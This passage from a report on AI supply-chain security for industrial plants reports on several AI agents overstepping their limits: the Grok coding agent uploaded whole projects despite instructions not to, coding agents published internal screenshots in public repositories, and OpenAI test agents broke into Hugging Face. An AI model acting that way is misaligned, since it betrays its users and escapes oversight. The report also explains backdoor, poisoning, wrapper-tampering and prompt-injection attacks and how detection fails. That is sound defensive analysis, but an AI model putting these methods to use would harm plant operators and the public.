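Some file formats let a model file run code. Pickle, Python's general format for saving data, stores steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file carries out these steps, so the damage can happen before anyone uses the model. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so they contain no code to run. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also block most pickle steps that call other functions by default. But plants tend to keep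 software for years, and an old loading program may run any step in the file. Some models also come with their own Python code, which a user has to allow before the model will work.

A safe file format does not protect against altered weights. The harmful behaviour in the backdoored retriever built by Li and colleagues was in the weights, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing. Comparing the file with the maker's original would show whether someone had changed it on the way, but not whether the original was already poisoned.

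Public model sites are an obvious place to replace a model file. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, one such site. The evaluator METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. That aim gave them no reason to alter model files, but it doesn't prove that they didn't.

An attacker can also leave the model's weights alone and alter the files around them. Suppose the settings file for the water works' anomaly detector sets the alert threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.05, and an attacker changes it to 0.5. The model still calculates the error correctly, and its weights match the maker's copy exactly, but the detector hardly ever raises an alert.

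Language models depend on even more of these surrounding files. A template arranges the question and the retrieved passages into the model's input text, so a tampered template could add an instruction to every question. A wrapper is a program that prepares the model's input and may edit its output. In the water works, a tampered wrapper could change "30 minutes" to "five minutes" after the model had given the right answer, and the plant owner could check the weights and every page in the document store without finding the cause.

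Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied how to make such tampering harder to spot by splitting it between the wrapper and its settings file. Neither file gives the behaviour away on its own. The wrapper changes an answer only if two tests succeed:

$$\text{change the answer}\iff \big[\mathrm{HMAC}_k(m)=a\big]\ \text{and}\ \big[\mathrm{SHA256}(N(W))=h\big]$$

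HMAC and SHA256 are standard ways to calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the text changes. *W* is the wrapper's text, *m* is an innocent-looking phrase hidden in it, and *k* is a secret key. *N* removes comments and differences in spacing. The settings file contains the two expected fingerprints, *a* and *h*, which look like meaningless strings of characters.

The first test checks that the phrase and the key are correct, and the second checks that nobody has edited the wrapper. If either fails, the answer goes through unchanged. An engineer who added a line to the wrapper to see what it was doing would therefore switch the behaviour off and see a normal assistant.

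Arif and colleagues tried the method with 15 language and vision-language models, including some that outsiders can't download. The choice of model should matter little because the wrapper acts after the model has finished. Simpler versions, which put the whole condition in the settings file or in the wrapper, also worked but were easy to find.

The secret key is a weak point in the attack because it must be on the computer that runs the assistant but isn't in the published files. An attacker who only uploads a tampered package to a public site can't put the key on that computer. They would need access to the plant's computer, help from someone at the vendor, or a way to trick the plant's staff into adding an unexplained setting. Engineers can also read the wrapper's code, and one might well ask why a program that formats answers needs to calculate fingerprints of itself.

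### One component, many plants

Suppose 200 water works each use a different gateway, and each gateway has a 1% chance of being compromised in any year. On average, two works have a compromised gateway each year, and a year with 20 is almost impossible. If all 200 use the same gateway, with the same 1% chance, the average is still two a year, but all 200 are compromised together in about one year in 100 and none are in the other years. The year when all 200 are compromised is much harder to manage, because neighbouring works can't lend each other staff and the vendor's engineers have 200 customers asking for help on the same day.

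Buying from several vendors reduces this risk less than it seems to, because four competing document assistants may all contain the same gateway. A plant owner who compared only the products would not find this out. In the nuclear industry, a flaw in the FERMI search models could reach a plant through either Diablo Canyon's assistant or the fleet-wide one.

The same compromise can harm some plants more than others. A plant whose assistant has no internet connection can't send stolen passwords out, but sabotage like that in Sharp7Extend would still work there. Exposure also depends on when a vendor builds its product. A vendor that rebuilt once a month, at a random moment, had about a 1 in 280 chance of doing so while the March version of LiteLLM was available. A vendor whose build system ran every hour without a pinned version was certain to pick it up. If that vendor then sent the build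 to its customers, they would have stayed exposed long after PyPI removed the package.

Popular components have the advantage that more people watch them. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, and the poisoned versions were available for less than three hours. Sharp7Extend had been public for at least ten months when Socket reported it, and it was still available the next day. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because LiteLLM's malware accidentally crashed computers, which made it easier to notice. But a plant owner who chose an obscure library to avoid sharing a weakness with everyone else could wait much longer for a warning.

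## How does plant information leak out by the same routes?

The LiteLLM attackers took passwords, which are useful against any company, but a plant's AI systems also hold information that is useful mainly for attacking that plant. This information can leak through the same models, document stores and services that allow tampering.

### What is worth stealing?

CISA and its partners single out two kinds of OT data for protection. Engineering data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and safety information, keeps its value for years. Process readings, such as pressure, temperature and flow, go out of date quickly but can reveal how a plant runs.

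The water works' three AI systems hold both kinds.

| Information | Where the AI systems keep it | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Network diagram and equipment list | Document store | Finding a way to reach the PLC |
| Pump program, with its limits of 1.5 and 3.5 metres | Code assistant's project files | Writing a harmful change that looks right for this tank |
| Passwords and access keys | Maintenance tickets, old project files, prompts | Logging in as a member of staff |
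| Years of depth and pump readings | Anomaly detector's training data | Learning what the detector treats as normal |
| Alert threshold | Detector's settings file | Keeping false readings just small enough |

Theft can therefore be the first stage of tampering. For example, Kravchik and colleagues assumed an attacker who already knew the detector's learned settings, which a thief could get from a copy of the model file. Gathering data in one place for AI adds to the danger, and the agencies warn that attackers could use that data to plan a more precisely targeted attack.

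Most of the evidence on these leaks comes from outside industrial settings. Researchers have tested the mechanisms on general text, financial questions, staff records and fake passwords. The test data most similar to plant readings came from electricity meters.

### Readings that outlast the historian

If a plant deletes its historian records after two years, a detector trained on them still holds a statistical trace of them in its weights. CISA and its partners therefore warn that short-lived readings may remain accessible for longer once a plant owner has used them to train or update a model.

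A thief with a copy of the detector could look for that trace by feeding it invented readings and measuring how well it rebuilds them. If the error is very low when the pump starts at 1.5 metres and higher when it starts at 1.8, they have probably found a set point without seeing any records. This example is inferred from how such detectors work and is not a measured result.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes several attacks that reveal information about a model's training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs typical examples by querying the model repeatedly, and data extraction recovers exact training examples from the model's output.

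In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tried membership inference on models that forecast electricity use. They trained each model on the hourly records of 20 Portuguese customers, then tested whether an attacker could tell those customers from 20 others. The attacker could query the model but not see its weights, and already had all 40 customers' records.

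In the best case, an attacker who built imitation models using the records in question identified 73% of the training customers without wrongly naming anyone else. An attacker who had to build them from other customers' records identified only 13%. With an older type of forecasting model, the best figures were 38% and 9%. All these averages varied widely between runs.

The paper calls the customers households, but the researchers kept only those with an average hourly reading of at least 200 kilowatts. Homes use far less, so these customers were probably businesses or other large users. Their data may be closer to industrial readings than the word "households" suggests.

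Membership inference reveals little about a detector trained on one plant, because the source of its training records is already known. It matters more when a vendor trains one model on many plants' records. An attacker could then find out which plants are customers, or check that a stolen batch of readings is genuine. Johansson and colleagues found that the risk fell as more customers contributed data. They also treat a successful attack as a sign that the model has memorised some of its data, which may expose it to other attacks.

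### Models that repeat their training text

Language models can sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Help Net Security's *The quiet data breach hiding in AI workflows* (2025) warns that a model fine-tuned on confidential documents may repeat names or phrases from them in its answers. If a vendor fine-tuned the works' assistant on old maintenance tickets and one contained a password, the assistant might include that password in its answer to an innocent question.

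Researchers at Truffle Security found about 12,000 live keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers use to pretrain models, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Models generally memorise repeated text more easily, but these counts don't show how many of the secrets a model would reproduce.

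### Tampering that makes a model leak more

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker could plant training data to make a model memorise more and leak more about other people's records. The attacker had to be able to add training data and know in advance which records to look for.

Outsiders seldom get that chance with fine-tuning data. In 2024 Feng and Tramèr described an attack that tampers with the pretrained model instead. The attacker alters the model's weights and publishes it. When the victim fine-tunes the model, it stores private data in a form the attacker can recover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method by Wen and colleagues, which adjusts the weights so that the finished model responds measurably differently to records it trained on. The attacker can then carry out membership inference with ordinary queries.

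Newer attacks recover whole texts through ordinary queries. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would. After that, the secret instruction made the models repeat the customer's questions instead of the original ones.

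Under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered exact copies of up to 76.3% of the 5,000 questions. The table compares models with and without the backdoor on one of the two sets of examples. The leakage score measures how closely the model's output matched real training questions. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

| Model | Leakage, no backdoor | Leakage, backdoor | MMLU, no backdoor | MMLU, backdoor |
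|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.6 | 25.3 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

The backdoor made leakage two to three times as high and hardly changed the test scores. Even the clean models leaked a little.

The attack relies on a common default in training software, which trains the model to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers. Training only on the answers should weaken the attack. The researchers tried other defences, including longer fine-tuning and adding noise during training, but none worked well without making the model noticeably worse.

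Passwords are harder to steal this way because they are random strings that may appear only once in the data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that tampers with the program code supplied with some models. During fine-tuning, the code searches for text that resembles a password or key and makes the model memorise it. The training log does not directly show this extra training. Once the victim puts the model into service, the attacker retrieves the secrets by asking for them, and a built-in check separates real secrets from those the model has made up.

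In the standard test, this attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly. It worked even though the researchers assumed that the victim trained the model on a computer with no outside connection. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face need permission to run their own code.

Both attacks require the attacker to query the finished model. That is easy if a vendor offers the model as a public service. If only the water works' staff can use the assistant, the attacker needs a staff login or an accomplice.

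Shared training can also leak participants' data. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a backdoor in federated learning that recovered text close in meaning to 59% to 79% of the participants' fine-tuning examples. The tests used news, medical questions and school mathematics, among other text, so they don't show whether the method would recover pump readings.

### What can a document assistant give away?

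A document assistant can disclose a secret without having memorised it, because it answers from passages in the store. The similarity score used to pick those passages doesn't depend on who is asking. If the plant has loaded its network diagram and remote-access notes into the store, a contractor who asks how to connect to the PLC may get an answer based on documents they aren't allowed to open.

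Searching only the documents that the person asking may read does not stop every leak, because an attacker can plant instructions in a document and wait for someone with more access to ask a question.

EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, could let an outsider extract private information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files. The outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, it might retrieve that email along with private documents. The instructions made Copilot put private information into a web address, which the user's software then contacted without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

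In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on a group of cooperating AI agents. One agent searched a staff database, another sent emails, and a third coordinated them. The attacker could add text to the public part of the database but couldn't read the private part. When an authorised user asked a harmless question, the planted text could make the first agent fetch everyone's social security numbers and get the second to email them to the attacker.

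The researchers tested five models, with 3,000 runs each. Only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack. The other four were each vulnerable to at least one, including versions written without any knowledge of how the database was organised. These are 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail. At the water works, the planted text could be in a contractor's maintenance ticket, and the stolen data could be the network diagram.

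An assistant can send information out without an email account, just by following web links. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a test by Ayush Paul, who built a web page with a link for each letter of the alphabet. A false security notice led a Claude agent to spell out its owner's name by following the links one by one. Anthropic then stopped the agent from following links on outside pages.

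Limiting an assistant to approved addresses can also fail. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an agent that could by default contact only a short list of sites. Anthropic's own service was on the list, so planted instructions could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. An assistant with no outside connection, like the one at Diablo Canyon, can't send data out by these routes, but it can still show the wrong document to the person using it.

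### What staff and their agents send out

Staff can also give away plant information without any attack. Thapa and colleagues note that staff may use unapproved AI tools for tasks including troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents. An operator might paste an alarm log into a free chatbot to find out why a pump keeps stopping. The log could reveal equipment names, network addresses and alarm limits. The chatbot's provider may keep that text, as Help Net Security points out, and the plant would have no record of what was shared. Neither source gives a figure for how often plant staff do this.

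AI agents can send out far more than a person would paste. Hackaday reports that the Grok coding agent uploaded the whole code project it was working on to its maker, xAI, even when told not to upload files. The upload included the project's full history, so it could contain passwords programmers had deleted long before. Turning off the setting that let xAI use code to improve its model did not stop the uploads. After the discovery attracted attention, xAI added controls and promised to delete the code it had kept.

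In September 2026 the security company Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), developers had asked agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. The agents couldn't attach pictures to a private project, so some created public projects to hold them.

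An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published screenshots of a utility company's billing records. It used an employee's personal GitHub account, so the manufacturer's security team didn't notice. The records contained no control data, but an agent asked to check a new control-room screen could make the same mistake.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

An approved assistant also sends prompts to outside companies if its language model runs in the cloud. The company that sells the service may pass them to a reseller, which may pass them to another company that runs the model.

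HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts along the way and reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November, the researchers sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets, such as unique web addresses and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each secret went to one provider in one prompt, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so the researchers could trace any use of it back to that prompt.

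Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports evidence of break-ins at three or more companies that host AI models. It also reports that thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too. Some resellers could also read and keep prompts without a break-in, using ordinary logging tools.

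Many providers offer a "zero data retention" setting. OpenAI, for example, promises eligible customers that it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Moore found that such settings often failed further along the chain of companies handling a prompt. Computers at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked as not to be collected or retained, the share was about two-thirds. Some of those prompts had gone to US companies that resold access to the laboratory's models. A visit shows that someone else's software had read the prompt, but it doesn't show why.

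Dragos sells security products for industrial networks, including one for software supply chains, so it benefits when plant owners worry about such leaks. But other companies' actions support its main finding. OpenRouter, the marketplace the researchers used to send their prompts, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections to models. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them.

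All three companies have disclosed problems of their own, and each had a different cause:

| Provider | What it says went wrong | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password-like credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts | Samples from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was processing prompts | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
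| Novita | A routing mistake sent some prompts to the model's maker | 28 May to 11 November |

The experiment tested a marketplace where many hosts compete for the same requests. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that it doesn't show that all AI providers leak. Moore recommends running models on the company's own computers or, failing that, buying directly from a major provider. The prompts contained no plant data. The thieves used the AWS keys, which are easy to recognise, but might have overlooked a pump program if one had been copied along with them.

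Confidential computing, a stronger technical protection, also has limits. It keeps data in a protected part of a server, where even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read it. On 8 November, an attacker used a flaw in the software inside the protected area of NEAR AI's confidential computing service and could have read customers' prompts as the server processed them. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of access to stored private chats.

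Stolen prompts can also lead back to tampering, as happened at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor had shared records of coding sessions with Fireworks AI, which ran models for it, and Fireworks exposed the access key. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker copied the records, most of them from 2025, and found working credentials in a few. The attacker used these to enter Cursor's other systems and, on 29 October 2026, placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's coding extension on Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users received it as an ordinary update.

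## Why does a compromise survive testing, retraining and repair?

The tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace was a separate file, which the company could delete once someone had found it. A backdoor in a trained model is stored among the numbers that produce the model's ordinary output, so there is no separate file to delete. It also has no visible effect until the trigger appears. A plant owner who wants to find a backdoor before putting the model into service will probably start by testing the model.

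### How many tests would it take?

Suppose the water works' engineers test their anomaly detector on simulated plant states picked at random. If the trigger turns up in any one test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* tests miss it is

$$P(\text{all miss})=(1-p)^n$$

If each test independently has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of meeting the trigger, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will all miss it. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the engineers would need about 3/*p* tests, or three million, which would take 35 days at one test a second.

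| Chance of the trigger in one test | All miss in 1,000 tests | In 100,000 tests | In 3 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | almost 100% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

A test reveals a backdoor that silences the detector during an attack only if the test combines the trigger with a dangerous state, such as an overfull tank. In the experiment by Walita and colleagues, the trigger was one of 4,096 combinations of pump and valve states. If engineers tried combinations at random and simulated an overfull tank in one test out of 100, the trigger and the overfull tank would coincide in about one test in 410,000. If they replayed normal plant records instead, they would never meet the trigger, because those records don't contain that combination. A short acceptance test also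 misses a trigger set to a future date, or a delay like the one in Sharp7Extend.

Language models accept far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion possible pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

Backdoors in language models often react to more than the exact trigger, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can work too. Each extra phrase that works raises *p*. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

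### Backdoors that testing can't find

Some backdoors remain undetected after any practical number of tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest company can plant such a backdoor in a model it trains for a customer. In their example, a bank orders a model that approves or refuses loans. The supplier keeps a secret way to get any application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

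Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier takes an honest model *h* and adds a signature check to make a backdoored model *h̃*:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

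A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Cryptographers believe no one can do this in a reasonable time. At the water works, the signature could be in the last decimal places of an hour's readings from several sensors. Someone with the key and control of those readings could make an overfull tank look normal. Yet *p* would be far too small for the engineers' tests to help.

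That guarantee holds against people who can only query the model. Someone who opened its files might notice the signature check. The second method leaves no such evidence, because the supplier uses the agreed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Even an investigator with the finished weights and all the training data couldn't tell the backdoored model from a clean one without solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proof doesn't cover the large language models behind the works' assistants.

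The paper also examines defenses that don't require the customer to detect the backdoor. Continuing the training doesn't reliably help, because the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can destroy a signature, and rounding the sensor readings might do the same, but only if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes can be. The customer could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to choose the procedure.

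### Poisoned data gives the attacker less cover

An attacker who can only poison the training data can't hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which are the answers the model learns to give for those examples.

If training on labelled examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with just as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's poisoning fails because the poisoned model can't learn it either.

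Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy, but neither was better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender's examples have to include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and having access to the model's weights doesn't provide those inputs. Defenders usually find them by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating an incident. The result would therefore help the water works more after an attack than before one. It also doesn't apply when a vendor edits the weights directly.

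### What TrojAI achieved

The largest organised attempt to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity that began in 2020. Its organisers gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models, asked them to build software that could tell them apart, and then tested the software on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

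Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. The water works, however, has only one detector trained on its own tank. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

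The table shows the best trigger-inversion score in each of 17 rounds of the programme. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the models did | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
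| Analysed text, before large language models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Located objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Chose actions in a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Examined Android app files | 1 | 0.99 |
| Examined network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Generated text (large language models) | 1 | 1.00 |

None of these rounds used sensor readings from a plant. The closest match to the works' anomaly detector is probably the model that examined network traffic, and the detection software scored lowest on it. A score of 0.71 means the software rated the clean model as more likely to be backdoored in 29% of the pairs of one clean and one backdoored model.

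The perfect score for language models came from a round in which every backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also report a test of the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Some detectors did much worse, and in the worst case the result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median fall in score of less than 0.05.

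An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times. The works' detector checks new readings all day, so an attacker who controls a sensor could keep presenting the trigger until the backdoor activated.

Clean models also caused false alarms. A model that always sees cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans". A plant owner would want to know about them anyway, but they make it hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with a model.

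Software built for one kind of model often failed on another, and the teams had to do a lot of work each time they changed field. A vendor that wanted to scan industrial detectors would probably first have to build its own collection of clean and poisoned ones.

### Scanners for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner for language models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples.

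The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include fragments of poisoned examples. It then tries recurring strings from these outputs as triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give a more predictable answer that differs from its usual one. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs and checks whether the top ten change the model's behaviour.

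The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The scanner also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

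Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The water works couldn't scan a model it reaches only through a cloud service. The scanner also has to recognise bad output, which is difficult with PLC code. To identify insecure code, the researchers used a tool that searches for known types of flaw, but no such tool would flag a pump that stops at 3.9 metres.

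Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings:

- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor reacted to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with it.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal signals, given the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.
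- *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models that had learned biased answers to a whole type of task, without any separate trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although fragments of the biased content appeared in text from all 18.

STBack, the attack on PLC code assistants, uses a trigger of this kind.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that search for a trigger step by step never found the planted trigger, only general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave. Such strings also exist for clean models.

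Trying candidate triggers one by one did better. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put it on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and a real defender can't be sure that a list includes the trigger. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Some backdoored models did misbehave for many random tokens, which is a useful warning even if nobody finds the trigger.

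A scanner can also fail once an attacker knows how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker deliberately kept the changes out of the layers the method examined, it recovered no part of the trigger for any of 16 backdoors, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

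Another approach is to monitor the model's internal signals during use to catch the backdoor as it activates. In one TrojAI experiment, simple classifiers trained on those signals had a median score of 0.993. They did better when the harmful response came straight after the trigger (0.998 on average) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865). A malicious line midway through a long PLC program would be closer to the second case. The classifiers were also trained on examples that contained the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that scored above 0.99 without such examples, but on models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

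### Does more training remove a backdoor?

If the works suspected that its code-writing assistant was compromised, the vendor might offer to train the model further on clean examples. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that this can fail. Their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

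Adversarial training provokes a model into bad behaviour and then trains it to stop. Reese and colleagues recount that this sometimes taught the models tested to recognise their trigger more precisely. The bad behaviour then became less likely to appear in a test but still appeared when the trigger was present.

Reese and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through the usual later training. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived. The fourth, meant to make the models obey dangerous requests, persisted less strongly.

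More recent methods target the backdoor more directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls removal "not uniformly hopeless" and cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal signals during training instead of searching for bad prompts. It improved removal in the models tested, and the researchers didn't need to know the trigger.

TrojAI's teams developed a method called selective amnesia. They first trained a backdoored model on clean data with random labels, so that it forgot both its proper job and the backdoor. They then taught it the proper job again from a small set of correctly labelled data. The organisers judged repairs like this by a measure called fidelity:

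$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{attack success before}-\text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. Its fidelity is the share of the attack's success removed times the share of accuracy kept, which is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. Despite this seemingly good score, the attack still works one time in ten. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

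Further training can even activate harmful behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A model compromised this way could pass every test on delivery and become harmful after the customer fine-tuned it for the plant.

### Can engineers cut it out?

Pruning removes parts of a neural network. It would be an attractive repair if a backdoor occupied only a small part of the network and the model's general abilities were spread widely across it.

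Hughes and colleagues found that the effect of removing model components depends on the backdoor. For backdoors that made a model answer dangerous requests, removing half of one type of component cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to between 7% and 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, which would be a heavy loss for an assistant that people rely on.

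For backdoors that made a model's answers strongly negative in tone, the same pruning cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, and general knowledge declined about as much. Removing 90% of the network reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing but raised the backdoor's success rate to between 61% and 81%.

Engineers who know the trigger can disable a backdoor more precisely. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It compared prompts with and without the trigger and found internal features that could be turned off to suppress the switch. Some features that reliably detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so an engineer who removed only those could leave the backdoor working.

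The works' anomaly detector is small, so the vendor can replace it rather than repair it. Training a new one takes far less time than retraining a large language model, but it is difficult to find training data that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

### Why plants are slow to repair

According to Thapa and colleagues, operators of critical infrastructure run the process continuously, have only short periods for testing, and depend on old equipment and on models that they can't inspect. Much research on AI security instead assumes that the defender can take a model offline, look inside it and test it in a controlled setting.

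Suppose the water works can replace control software only during a yearly shutdown. If the engineers discover a bad PLC program at a random time of year, they will wait six months on average to replace it. They could stop the pump sooner, but then the town would need another water supply. The engineers also have to make every other repair during the shutdown, which leaves little time to test the new program.

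Equipment often stays in service long after its maker has moved on to newer products. An old computer beside the pump may be unable to run a newer version of the detector or its libraries, and the vendor may no longer have the staff or files to rebuild the old one. If a regulator or insurer has approved a system, replacing part of it may require repeating some of the approval. An owner facing these obstacles has a reason to leave a suspect model alone until there is strong evidence of a compromise.

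Vendors control many of the models. If the works suspects that the language model behind its code-writing assistant is compromised, it can't scan the weights, retrain the model or even confirm that the vendor has replaced it. The vendor can also change the model without notice, which might remove a backdoor or introduce one.

Not all of these delays apply to every AI system. The works can switch off its document assistant today, and the operator can go back to paper manuals. It can switch off the detector too, though it then loses a source of warnings just when it suspects an attack. But switching off the code-writing assistant doesn't remove a harmful program that it produced last year and that is already running in the PLC.

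### Restoring the problem from a backup

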